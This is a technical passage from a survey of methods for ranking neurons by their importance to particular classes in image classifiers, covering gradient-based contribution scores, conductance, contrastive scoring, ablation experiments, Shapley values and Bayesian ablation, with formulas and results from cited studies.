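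The score uses zero as the baseline for a neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 on every input therefore gets a high score for any class to which it has a large positive weight, even though it acts just like a bias. Subtracting the neuron's mean activation over all inputs from $\bar a_{j,c}$ would remove this constant part.

### Contributions that rival classes share

A contribution that two classes share, like n2's to cat and dog in the four-neuron example, can't decide between them because softmax responds only to differences between logits. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit changes nothing:

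$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+t}}=\frac{e^{t}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{t}\sum_k e^{z_k}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This makes plain contributions partly arbitrary. Adding 2 to n4's weight for each of the three classes would raise its contribution on the average cat from 0.5 to 2.5 and put it at the top of the cat ranking, but the classifier would give the same probabilities on every input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same point about gradients, because adding the same function to every logit can change the logits' gradients in any way without changing the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heatmaps of the image regions behind a decision. In a network altered this way, heatmaps computed from the logits no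 longer located a soccer ball correctly, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

Scoring the difference between two logits solves the problem. For class $c$ against rival $r$, the score is

$$D_j(c,r)=(w_{c,j}-w_{r,j})\,\bar a_{j,c}$$

Anything added to both weights cancels. *Contrastive Concept Importance* shows how much can cancel in a real network, using concepts (directions in the penultimate layer) instead of neurons. Several of the concepts that raised the beagle logit most also raised the English foxhound logit a lot, probably because they represent features common to hounds. The same concepts favoured "beagle" more clearly over "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed the network confuses with beagles less often. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts by contrastive score changed one class's lead over the other more than removing two random concepts did.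 The improvement over a plain class-wise ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class, which a plain ranking isn't designed to find.

With 1,000 classes, a single rival is often too narrow a choice. Subtracting a neuron's average contribution over all classes is simple, but most of those classes were never serious candidates. A better option is to weight each rival by how close it came to winning:

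$$I^{\text{contrast}}_{j,c}(x)=a_j\Big(w_{c,j}-\sum_{r\neq c}\alpha_r\,w_{r,j}\Big),\qquad \alpha_r=\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}}$$

On the average cat input in the four-neuron example, dog gets a weight of 0.89 and truck 0.11. The weights differ from image to image, so this score has to be computed for each image before averaging. It is also closely related to the gradient of the class's probability $p_c$:

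$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_j}=p_c(1-p_c)\Big(w_{c,j}-\sum_{r\neq c}\alpha_r\,w_{r,j}\Big)$$

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is close to zero when the network is confident, so averaging gradients of the probability would make the ranking depend mostly on images the network is uncertain about. The contrastive score avoids this by leaving the factor out.

The weighting comes from a 2022 method for explaining decisions by pixels and image regions. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) retested that method in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction given by each type of score. Changes based on plain scores, or on scores with the average over classes subtracted, mostly raised the logit. Changes based on the weighted scores, or on scores with only the strongest rival subtracted, raised the probability and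 the accuracy. In a second test, on photographs of birds, they kept only the regions that favoured the runner-up class and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with plain Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the weighted version. They did not remove neurons in these tests, but the argument about logits is the same for neurons as for pixels.

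### Gradients in earlier layers

Before the penultimate layer, a neuron's activation passes through further layers on its way to the logit, and no single weight connects the two. The usual substitute for the weight is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when the activation changes slightly. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, average it over the $HW$ positions $p$ of a convolutional neuron's map:

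$$g_{j,c}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_{j,p}}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this value for every neuron. To test whether the score depends on the class or only on the individual image, they computed it in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for 10,000 images of animals. The rank correlation between two images' scores averaged 0.817 when the images showed the same species and 0.076 when they showed different ones. A network that sets negative values to zero is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each of many regions of its input space. They suggest that scores are more similar within a class because fewer region boundaries separate images of the same class than images of different classes.

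The two correlations are less informative than they look, because two zebra photographs share a logit as well as a subject. In the penultimate layer the gradient is the weight $w_{c,j}$, so the correlation within a class would be exactly 1 whatever the photographs showed. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the scores depend only weakly on the image and can be computed well enough from photographs of unrelated things, which they relied on to build classifiers for unseen classes. Much of the gap between 0.817 and 0.076 may therefore come from the choice of logit. Like a weight, the gradient score is a property of the class. It describes how the neuron's activation would affect the class's score, not how strongly the neuron activates on images of that class.

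A neuron can have a large gradient but add nothing to a class's score because it is never active on that class. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives such a neuron an importance of zero, and also makes the importance independent of the neuron's scale. In the penultimate layer, this product exactly equals the neuron's weight for the class times its activation.

In earlier layers, activation times gradient can still be wrong, because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes in the activation. Suppose the logit is $\min(y,1)$ and the neuron's activation $y$ is 2. The neuron produces the entire logit, but a small change in $y$ has no effect, which is called saturation, so the gradient and the score are zero. The score can also be too high. If the logit is $\max(y-1,0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, eleven times the actual logit of 0.1. Both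 examples are adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), with minor errors in its formulas corrected.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own score, conductance, adds up gradients along the way from an uninformative input to the real one. It builds on integrated gradients, a method for crediting pixels. That method starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves to the actual input $x$ in a straight line, through the points $x'+s(x-x')$ for $s$ from 0 to 1. Each pixel $i$ gets the credit

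$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

with the gradient taken at each point on the line. The credits of all the pixels add up to $z_c(x)-z_c(x')$, the amount by which the logit changed along the way.

In an ordinary feed-forward network, a pixel can affect the logit only through the neurons of whichever hidden layer one chooses. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into one term per neuron:

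$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Keeping only the term for neuron $j$ and adding up over all the pixels gives the credit that flows through that neuron:

$$\text{Cond}_{j,c}=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

In this form conductance was expensive, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over pixels is just the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes along the line. Conductance then simplifies to

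$$\text{Cond}_{j,c}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{ds}\,ds\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{k}\left(a_j^{(k)}-a_j^{(k-1)}\right)$$

A neuron's score is the sum, over $n$ steps, of the change in its activation times the logit's sensitivity to the neuron at that step. For a convolutional neuron, the score also sums over all positions in its map. To rank neurons for a class, one averages each neuron's score over the class's images.

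In the saturation example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 as $y$ rises from 0 to 1, then 0 as $y$ rises from 1 to 2, so the neuron's conductance is 1, the whole logit. In any layer, the conductances of all the neurons add up to $z_c(x)-z_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In the penultimate layer, where the gradient is always $w_{c,j}$, conductance reduces to $w_{c,j}\,(a_j(x)-a_j(x'))$, which is the weight-times-activation score measured from the baseline instead of from zero.

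The choice of baseline can therefore change the ranking. A neuron that detects dark areas might be as active on a black image as on a photograph of a black widow spider, and then get a score of zero for the spider class. Averaging over many baselines makes the ranking depend less on any one of them. Another option is to scale the hidden layer's own activations up from zero, which needs no baseline image. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this for concept directions in ResNet-50.

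Completeness also doesn't determine how the total is divided among the neurons. Suppose the logit is $a_1a_2$, the product of two neurons' activations. Both activations are 0 on the baseline, and on the image $a_1$ is 1 and $a_2$ is 0, so the logit is 0 on both. A straight line between these activations gives each neuron a credit of 0. But a straight line between two images can become a winding path in a hidden layer. If $a_2$ first rises to 1, then $a_1$ rises to 1, and then $a_2$ falls back to 0, the first neuron gets a credit of 1 and the second gets −1, even though the second is inactive on both images. These credits still add up to 0, as completeness requires. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the same function and path, with inputs in place of neurons, to refute a published claim about which methods satisfy completeness and some related conditions.

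### How well conductance did in tests

Dhamdhere and colleagues first tested whether conductance predicts the effect of removing a neuron. They used 100 ImageNet images and a GoogLeNet classifier with 5,484 neurons in the layers they studied. For each image, they switched off the ten neurons with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded the drop in the winning logit. They did the same with the top ten neurons under each of the other scores, and repeated the comparison on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. One of the other scores, internal influence, adds up gradients along the line but leaves out how much the neuron's activation changes.

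| Score | Correlation with drop, images | Correlation with drop, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance clearly beat activation, but the simpler gradient times activation beat conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, since removing one neuron at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The two scores may instead measure different things. Suppose two neurons with activations of 1 feed a logit of $\min(a_1+a_2,1)$. Conductance along a straight line gives each neuron 0.5. Gradient times activation gives each 0, which correctly predicts that removing only one leaves the logit unchanged. Removing both lowers the logit by 1, which only conductance predicts.

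The next test switched off several neurons per image. Switching off neurons in order of conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 neurons on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the top ten by internal influence changed the prediction for 5 images. These neurons were chosen separately for each image, so the result doesn't show that a ranking averaged over a class would work as well.

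In the feature-selection test, Dhamdhere and colleagues did average each neuron's score over a class, using about 30 images per class from four sets of five ImageNet classes. For each set, they kept the neurons with the highest average for any class in it, trained a new linear classifier on those neurons alone, and tested it on about 20 other images per class.

| Score used to choose neurons | Accuracy with 5 neurons | With 10 | With 20 |
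|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

The 12-point lead with five neurons is substantial, but the lead of about 3 points with 20 neurons could be chance with so few test images. Because the test uses a new classifier, it shows which neurons carry information about the classes, not which ones the original network uses.

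*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* tests a class-wise ranking more directly. It ranks neurons in ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, by their average conductance over ImageNet's lemon images, then removes them in that order. Accuracy on lemons fell quickly, both in the layer just before the output and in an early convolutional layer. When the convolutional layer's lowest-ranked neurons were removed first, the network became very accurate on lemons, while the median class did worse than under random removal. The network may only have been labeling more images as lemons, since accuracy on lemon images doesn't count other images mislabeled as lemons.

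Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrating gave no benefit on small images of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their baselines and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.7 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network by fixed rules, had an average error of 145.7, but it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against the single gradient in most cases because of saturation.

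### Contribution decomposition

All of these scores rate neurons one by one, but networks usually recognise things through groups of neurons. Melander and colleagues look for such groups with a method called contribution decomposition, or CODEC. They compute what amounts to conductance for 50,000 images and several layers of ResNet-50, with ten steps and the winning logit as the target. This produces a table for each layer, with one row per neuron and one column per image.

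A neuron's positive and negative contributions are summed separately over the positions of its map. In early layers the two sums were strongly correlated, so neurons that raised the class's logit a lot at some positions also tended to lower it a lot at others. This correlation weakened in later layers. Ranking neurons by net contribution can therefore underrate those in early layers whose large positive and negative effects cancel.

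Next, they train a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. It learns a set of "modes", each a pattern of neurons that tend to contribute together, and rebuilds each image's contributions $\mathbf{c}$ from a few of them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}=\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{z}$$

Each column of $\mathbf{D}$ is one mode, and the loadings in $\mathbf{z}$ indicate how strongly each mode is present in the image. Loadings below a threshold become zero. With three times as many modes as neurons, the reconstructions explained 85% of the variance on average.

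The autoencoder is trained without class labels, so linking modes to classes is a separate step. Melander and colleagues correlate each mode's loadings with a variable that is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others. The neurons' weights in the best-matching mode then give a ranking for that class. For "black widow", removing the top 2% of neurons from the two best modes greatly reduced accuracy on the class and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the top neurons were kept, the network could recognise little except black widows.

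They ran the same procedure on activations for comparison. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and their modes correlated more strongly with classes, especially in the middle of the network. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of logit. Each column of the table describes contributions to the highest logit for that image, and gradients depend heavily on which logit is chosen, as the animal images showed. Contributions would therefore differ between predicted classes even where activations did not.

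The removal experiments don't have this problem, because they measure the effect on the network's accuracy. In ResNet-50, removing fewer neurons was enough to wipe out a class when they were ranked by contribution modes rather than activation modes. The contrast was more striking in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. There, activation modes correlated better with the classes than contribution modes did in two of the three kinds of layer studied. Yet in the main stream of patch features, removing the top neurons of activation modes in the later half of the network reduced accuracy more on other classes than on the target class. Removing the top neurons of contribution modes still affected the target class most, though less precisely than in ResNet-50.

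Melander and colleagues mostly explain the winning logit alone, so the contributions they compute can include evidence that also supports the runner-up. They also tried explaining the difference between the top two logits. The contributions were about as sparse as before, and the autoencoder again explained over 85% of the variance in the four layers they analysed.

### Cost, exactness and baselines

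| Score | Passes per image | Do the credits add up? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times activation | One forward | Yes, to the logit minus its bias, but only in the penultimate layer | Zero activation |
| Gradient | One forward, one backward | No | None |
| Gradient times activation | One forward, one backward | Only if the rest of the network is linear | Usually zero activation |
| Conductance | One forward and one backward per step | Yes, to the logit's change from the baseline, apart from rounding between steps | An input such as a black image |
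| Contribution modes | As for the contributions, plus training an autoencoder | Approximately | As for the contributions |

Scoring a difference between two logits takes no more computation than scoring one, since a single backward pass can start from the difference. Integration also takes less time than the number of steps suggests. For 50,000 images and 16 layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues needed 4.1 hours on one graphics processor for integration with ten steps, and 1.3 hours for a variant of gradient times activation. The gap was wider on a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, where integration took about 8 seconds per input, compared with 0.7 for the variant.

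Even with completeness, the contributions of neurons inside a transformer block explain only part of the logit, however many steps one takes. Each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so information can bypass these neurons. In the vision transformer, removing a block's entire feed-forward or attention layer lowered performance by only about 10%.

For the penultimate layer, there is little reason to use anything more complicated than weight times activation, preferably computed on a difference between logits. In earlier layers, gradient times activation is a sensible first choice, and conductance can check for neurons it might miss because of saturation. If the two methods disagree strongly about a neuron, removing it, both alone and together with others, shows how the network behaves without it.

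## Scoring neurons by removing them

Contribution scores estimate a neuron's effect on a class from activations, weights and gradients. Removal experiments measure this effect directly by disabling the neuron and testing how well the network still recognises each class. They don't require a rule for dividing a logit among neurons, but the result depends on what replaces the neuron's activation, how many neurons are removed at once, and how the drop in performance is measured.

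### The class accuracy drop

The usual score starts from the network's accuracy on each class, the share of that class's images that it labels correctly. The researcher measures this on images kept out of training, ablates neuron $j$, and measures it again. The difference is the class accuracy drop:

$$\Delta_{j,c}=\text{acc}_c-\text{acc}_c^{(-j)}$$

The researcher then restores the neuron, repeats the process for every other neuron, and, for each class, sorts the neurons by the drop each one caused. The rest of the network stays unchanged, because retraining would let other neurons compensate for the missing one. Each neuron requires one pass over all the test images, which gives its score for every class.

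The bed neuron, whose removal lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points but hardly changed overall accuracy, comes from an experiment of this kind. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from three layers of AlexNet and measured accuracy on 200 test images for each of the 365 kinds of place. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. The largest drop was 50 points, for "waterfall", after the removal of a neuron that responds to waterfalls. Overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. Accuracy rose slightly on a few classes that had no obvious connection to what the removed neuron responded to.

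Small drops in accuracy are hard to interpret. A single image changes a class's accuracy by half a percentage point when the class has 200 images, and by two points when it has 50, as in Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet data. With only 50 images, many neurons will tie on any given class. The top few neurons may stand out clearly, but the order further down is mostly due to chance.

Removing almost anything from a layer might hurt some classes more than others, so Zhou and colleagues also compared removing neurons with removing random directions. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation, which erases a random mixture of all the neurons. In late layers of both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a neuron generally hurt its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so the class-specific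 damage depends at least partly on the neurons themselves.

### Removing several neurons at once

To find sets of neurons that a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues removed neurons greedily. At each step, they tested every remaining neuron and removed the one whose loss lowered the class's accuracy most. Removing five neurons this way lowered class accuracy by about 28 points on average across all classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets had almost no effect. The greedy figures may be somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have chosen the neurons and measured the damage on the same images. That would favor neurons whose removal happened to do more damage on those particular images, a bias that random sets don't have.

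In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by ranking neurons on training images and measuring the loss of accuracy on other images. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place, and ranked the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer once, by how much class accuracy fell when each was removed alone. They measured class accuracy with a two-way test that gives equal weight to images of the class and images of everything else, so guessing scores 50%.

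| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| Top 20 for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The two-way scores understate the damage. If the network rarely mistakes other places for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means it recognises about 7%.

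In the last two rows, removing the top 20 neurons shows that the network relies on them to recognise ski resorts, while removing all the others shows that the top 20 are nearly enough to tell ski resorts from other places. The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is good evidence that, in this layer, removing neurons one at a time identifies the ones a class depends on. The other 492 neurons may still contain information about ski resorts, since a photograph of a ski resort counts as an error even when just one of the other 364 classes has a slightly higher logit.

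### What single removals miss

Morcos and colleagues explain how dropout, a common training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, can produce backup neurons. Copying the information in one neuron to several others protects the network against dropout, but dropout doesn't encourage more copies than the network needs to keep working at the dropout rate used in training. Removing one copy after training changes little, even though removing all of them can change a lot.

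Zhou and colleagues got results consistent with this account when they trained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer. The neurons' largest drops in class accuracy became much smaller throughout that layer but grew in the layer before it. Small drops across a whole layer may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than whether the layer matters.

To see how this affects a ranking, suppose a network recognises cats if its whisker neuron and at least one of its two fur neurons are working. A fourth neuron has no effect on the result.

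| Neuron | Drop in cat accuracy when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 100% | 2/3 |
| Fur 1 | 0% | 1/6 |
| Fur 2 | 0% | 1/6 |
| Unused | 0% | 0 |

Single removals can't distinguish the fur neurons from the unused one, although removing both fur neurons leaves the network unable to recognise any cat. Greedy removal can't distinguish them either, because it removes the whisker neuron first, which brings accuracy down to zero, and later removals can't lower it further. The Shapley values in the last column do separate the fur neurons from the unused one.

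For this reason, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed growing sets of neurons. Removing a set often does more damage than the single removals combined, which they attribute to redundancy in networks with far more neurons than necessary.

Removing more neurons can also have a smaller effect. In the study of speech and cognitive impairment by Zhao and colleagues, removing the top 0.5% of "healthy" neurons from Kimi-Audio raised the average probability of the answer "impaired" by 0.267. Removing the top 1%, which includes all of those neurons, raised it by only 0.064. Removing the additional neurons apparently offset most of the effect of removing the first 0.5%, so a neuron's rank doesn't determine what its removal will do in combination with others.

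### Shapley values

The Shapley value handles such combinations by measuring a neuron's effect in every possible subset of the others. The HINT method uses it to share credit within a probe. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the network itself. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ neurons and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working. The value of neuron $j$ is

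$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding neuron $j$ to the subset $S$. The formula averages this gain over all subsets of the same size, and then over all sizes. Equivalently, one can add the neurons in random order and average the rise in performance when $j$ is added. In the cat example, the whisker neuron completes the working set unless it comes first among the three useful neurons, so its value is 2/3. Each fur neuron completes the set only when the whisker neuron comes first and that fur neuron comes second, which happens in one of the six orders, so its value is 1/6.

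The formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- The values of all the neurons add up to the performance of the full network, minus whatever remains with every neuron ablated.
- A neuron that never changes performance gets zero.
- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every subset get the same value.
- If one performance measure is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

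The last condition implies that, when every class has the same number of test images, a neuron's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the separate classes. Drops in class accuracy average to the drop in overall accuracy in the same way.

Shapley values still compress complicated interactions into one number. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent and do harm when only one is present. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the first two cases and 50% in the third. Adding the first neuron lowers accuracy by 30 points if the second is absent and raises it by 30 if the second is present, so its Shapley value is zero. The same is true of the second neuron. Zero fairly summarizes what the pair adds, but it doesn't show that removing just one of them lowers accuracy by 30 points.

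### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Twenty neurons already have over a million subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put all the neurons in a random order.
2. Starting with the full network, ablate them in that order without restoring any. Credit each neuron with the fall in performance at its turn.
3. Once performance falls below a threshold, stop measuring and credit the remaining neurons with zero for this round. This is called truncation.
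4. Update each neuron's average credit and a confidence interval around it.
5. In the next round, measure only neurons whose interval still contains the $k$-th highest average. Stop when no such neurons remain.

The last step treats the neurons as a multi-armed bandit, a problem of dividing samples among options whose values are unknown. The algorithm concentrates its sampling on neurons near the boundary of the top $k$ (100 in these experiments), since the others are clearly in or out. On SqueezeNet, a smaller image classifier, this required 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling did, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Truncation saved roughly another factor of ten.

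Truncation saves so much computation because large networks break quickly. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, stops working after losing about 10% of its 17,216 neurons at random, so nearly all the credit comes from networks that are still at least 90% intact. This limits how well the method detects backup neurons in practice. When a neuron is removed before the network breaks, a given duplicate of it is already missing only about 5% of the time, so neurons with duplicates still get much less credit than equally useful ones without. More sampling wouldn't change this, because the cause is how quickly the network breaks.

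### Results on Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou first computed each neuron's value for overall accuracy and tested these values on 25,000 ImageNet images that they had not used for scoring. Removing the top 10 neurons lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random neurons did not change accuracy. The network's redundancy has limits, since losing 30 of its 17,216 neurons was enough to make it fail. Many of the most valuable neurons were in early layers.

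For class-wise values, they measured performance by accuracy on a single class, using 25 images for scoring and another 25 for testing. They also excluded the 20% of neurons that mattered most for overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 neurons severely damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. Part of this selectivity comes from the exclusion, which removes neurons that a class shares with many others. The list for zebras, for example, contains neurons that matter especially for that class, but it can omit some that the network needs most to recognise a zebra.

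In a comparison with conductance on the carousel class, removing the top 10 neurons by Shapley value left accuracy at 20%, and removing the top 20 left it at 8%. Removing the same numbers of neurons ranked by conductance left it at 64% and 40%. The gap is large even with only 25 test images, but the comparison favours Shapley values because they directly measure the drop in accuracy being tested, while conductance measures contributions to a logit.

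Neuron Shapley is slow to compute. Its values for overall accuracy took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report a similar time for conductance, 19 hours, but they computed it separately for each neuron. The simplified formula for conductance gets every neuron's score from the same gradients, so their setting of 50 steps on 100 images would take only 5,000 backward passes. Neuron Shapley took 3,000 rounds, most with up to 1,500 evaluations on a batch of 128 images. Ranking neurons for every class also requires measuring every class, so using 25 images for each of 1,000 classes would mean 25,000 images per evaluation.

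### Shapley values in continual learning

Recent work uses the same estimation method to decide which neurons to protect. In continual learning, a network learns tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, compute Shapley values after each task, freeze the weights of the top neurons, and train the others on the next task. When they split ImageNet into ten tasks, each task is a group of 100 classes, so the method ranks neurons for each group.

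Their ResNet-18 reached 57.8% accuracy when given the task each image came from, compared with 51.4% for the best competing method that also stored no old images. The ResNet-18's performance on earlier tasks did not decline. Without the task information, it reached 41.3% (39.4% according to the table of resource use), compared with 38.4% for the competing method, whose results varied by nearly four points between runs. Training took 47 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 38 for the competing method.

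These results show that Shapley values are practical to compute on a mid-sized network and useful, but not that simpler rankings would do worse. Vahedifar and colleagues' method beat another freezing method, WSN, by almost 16 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. They say this comparison isolates the benefit of choosing neurons by Shapley value, but WSN selects individual weights during training, so the methods differ in more than how they score importance. A cleaner comparison would be to freeze the neurons that cause the largest drops when removed one at a time.

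### Bayesian ablation

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, turn the usual question around. Instead of asking how well the network performs with certain neurons missing, they ask which neurons are likely to be present, given that it performs well. A mask $m$ contains a 1 for each neuron that stays and a 0 for each ablated one. If $p_t(m)$ is the accuracy on task $t$ under that mask, and all masks are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a mask given success is

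$$P(m\mid t,\text{correct})=\frac{p_t(m)/(1-p_t(m))}{\sum_{m'}p_t(m')/(1-p_t(m'))}$$

From this distribution, they compute the probability $q_j$ that neuron $j$ is present, and score the neuron by how far $q_j$ is from a coin flip:

$$\text{importance}_j=1-H(q_j),\qquad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

An irrelevant neuron is present half the time and scores 0. Scores are close to 1 both for neurons the task depends on, which are nearly always present, and for neurons that interfere with it, which are nearly always absent. A class ranking based on this score would therefore also need $q_j$ to distinguish helpful neurons from harmful ones.

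The formula uses odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of plain accuracy because good and bad masks would otherwise look too similar. Suppose accuracy is 95% with a neuron and 50% without it, regardless of which other neurons are removed. With odds, $q_j$ is 0.95 and the importance is 0.71. With plain accuracy, $q_j$ would be 0.66 and the importance only 0.07. Odds work less well for classes with few test images, where a mask is more likely to reach perfect accuracy and so have infinite odds.

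Nam and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts the properties of 350 animals. The network has 36 tasks, one for each kind of property, and the layer they ablated has 24 neurons that encode the task. The correlation between a neuron's importance and its activation was 0.66, but many highly active neurons had little importance. Knowing the whole mask reduced uncertainty about the task by 82.6% on average, while knowing whether one neuron was present reduced it by about 4.2%.

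Testing all 16.8 million masks of these 24 neurons on every task took nearly 100 hours of GPU time. A neural network trained to propose good masks came close to the exact distribution with about 1% of the computation, though small differences remained. If all masks are equally likely, a typical mask removes half of the neurons, but Inception-v3 fails when just a tenth are removed. Large classifiers would therefore need a starting distribution that favours masks with few removals.

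### What replaces the neuron

Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change both the size and the direction of the neuron's measured effect. The three common choices are zero, the neuron's mean activation over many inputs, and its activation on another randomly chosen input (resampling).

In the four-neuron classifier from the first section, cat leads truck by 2.6 on the average cat input. Neuron n4 has an activation of 1 there and favours truck. Setting that activation to zero raises cat's lead to 3.1, so n4 appears to reduce the lead. Setting it to n4's mean over the three classes, 1.33, lowers the lead to 2.43, so n4 appears to increase it. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Setting n4 to zero removes its entire output, while setting it to the mean removes only the information that n4 is less active on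 cats than usual.

Resampling also removes this information, but it only uses activations that the neuron takes on real inputs. On a cat input, n1's activation is replaced with its activation on the cat, dog or truck input, which are 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1. Cat's lead over dog is then 0.5, −0.9 or −0.95, so the network still predicts "cat" a third of the time. Using the mean activation, 1.1, gives a lead of −0.45, which is the average of those three leads, but the network then always predicts "dog". Two replacements with the same average effect on logits can therefore have different effects on accuracy.

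Experiments have not settled whether replacing a neuron's activations with zero or with their mean does less damage. Morcos and colleagues removed increasingly large sets of neurons from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that using the mean was significantly more damaging than using zero. Amjad and colleagues studied simpler networks without convolutions and found a few cases where the mean was slightly less damaging. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive.

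One likely reason for Morcos and colleagues' result is that many neurons are inactive on most inputs, so zero is a normal activation for them. A layer with many neurons set to their means, by contrast, may be unlike any that occurred in training. The mean makes more sense for neurons that are active on nearly every input, because setting them to zero also removes a constant that later layers depend on.

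How a neuron is set to zero also matters. Zhou and colleagues zeroed its weights and bias, while Morcos and colleagues changed its activation. If batch normalization follows the weights, zeroing them can leave the neuron with a constant nonzero output. Changing the activation directly avoids this.

### Accuracy, logits and shifted thresholds

Accuracy changes only when a prediction does. On the average cat input, only removing n1, of the four neurons, changes the prediction, so the other three all score zero. The change in a class's logit is a finer measure, but it includes contributions that other classes share, such as n2's to both cat and dog. Measuring how far the class's logit exceeds those of other classes avoids both problems.

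Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but they barely change when a confident decision becomes less confident. In a two-class task, lowering the logit lead from 6 to 4 reduces the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%, while lowering the lead from 1 to −1 reduces the probability from 73% to 27%. Zhao and colleagues therefore require an effect on both the lead and the probability before they count a set of neurons as special.

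Removing neurons can also lower accuracy on a class by making the network less likely to choose that class, without making it worse at recognising it. For example, removing the "healthy" neurons in Kimi-Audio mainly shifted the threshold between the two answers, for healthy and impaired speakers alike. Adding the same constant to every recording's score for "impaired" would reproduce 91% of the effect, and the order of the recordings, from most to least likely to be impaired, stayed mostly the same.

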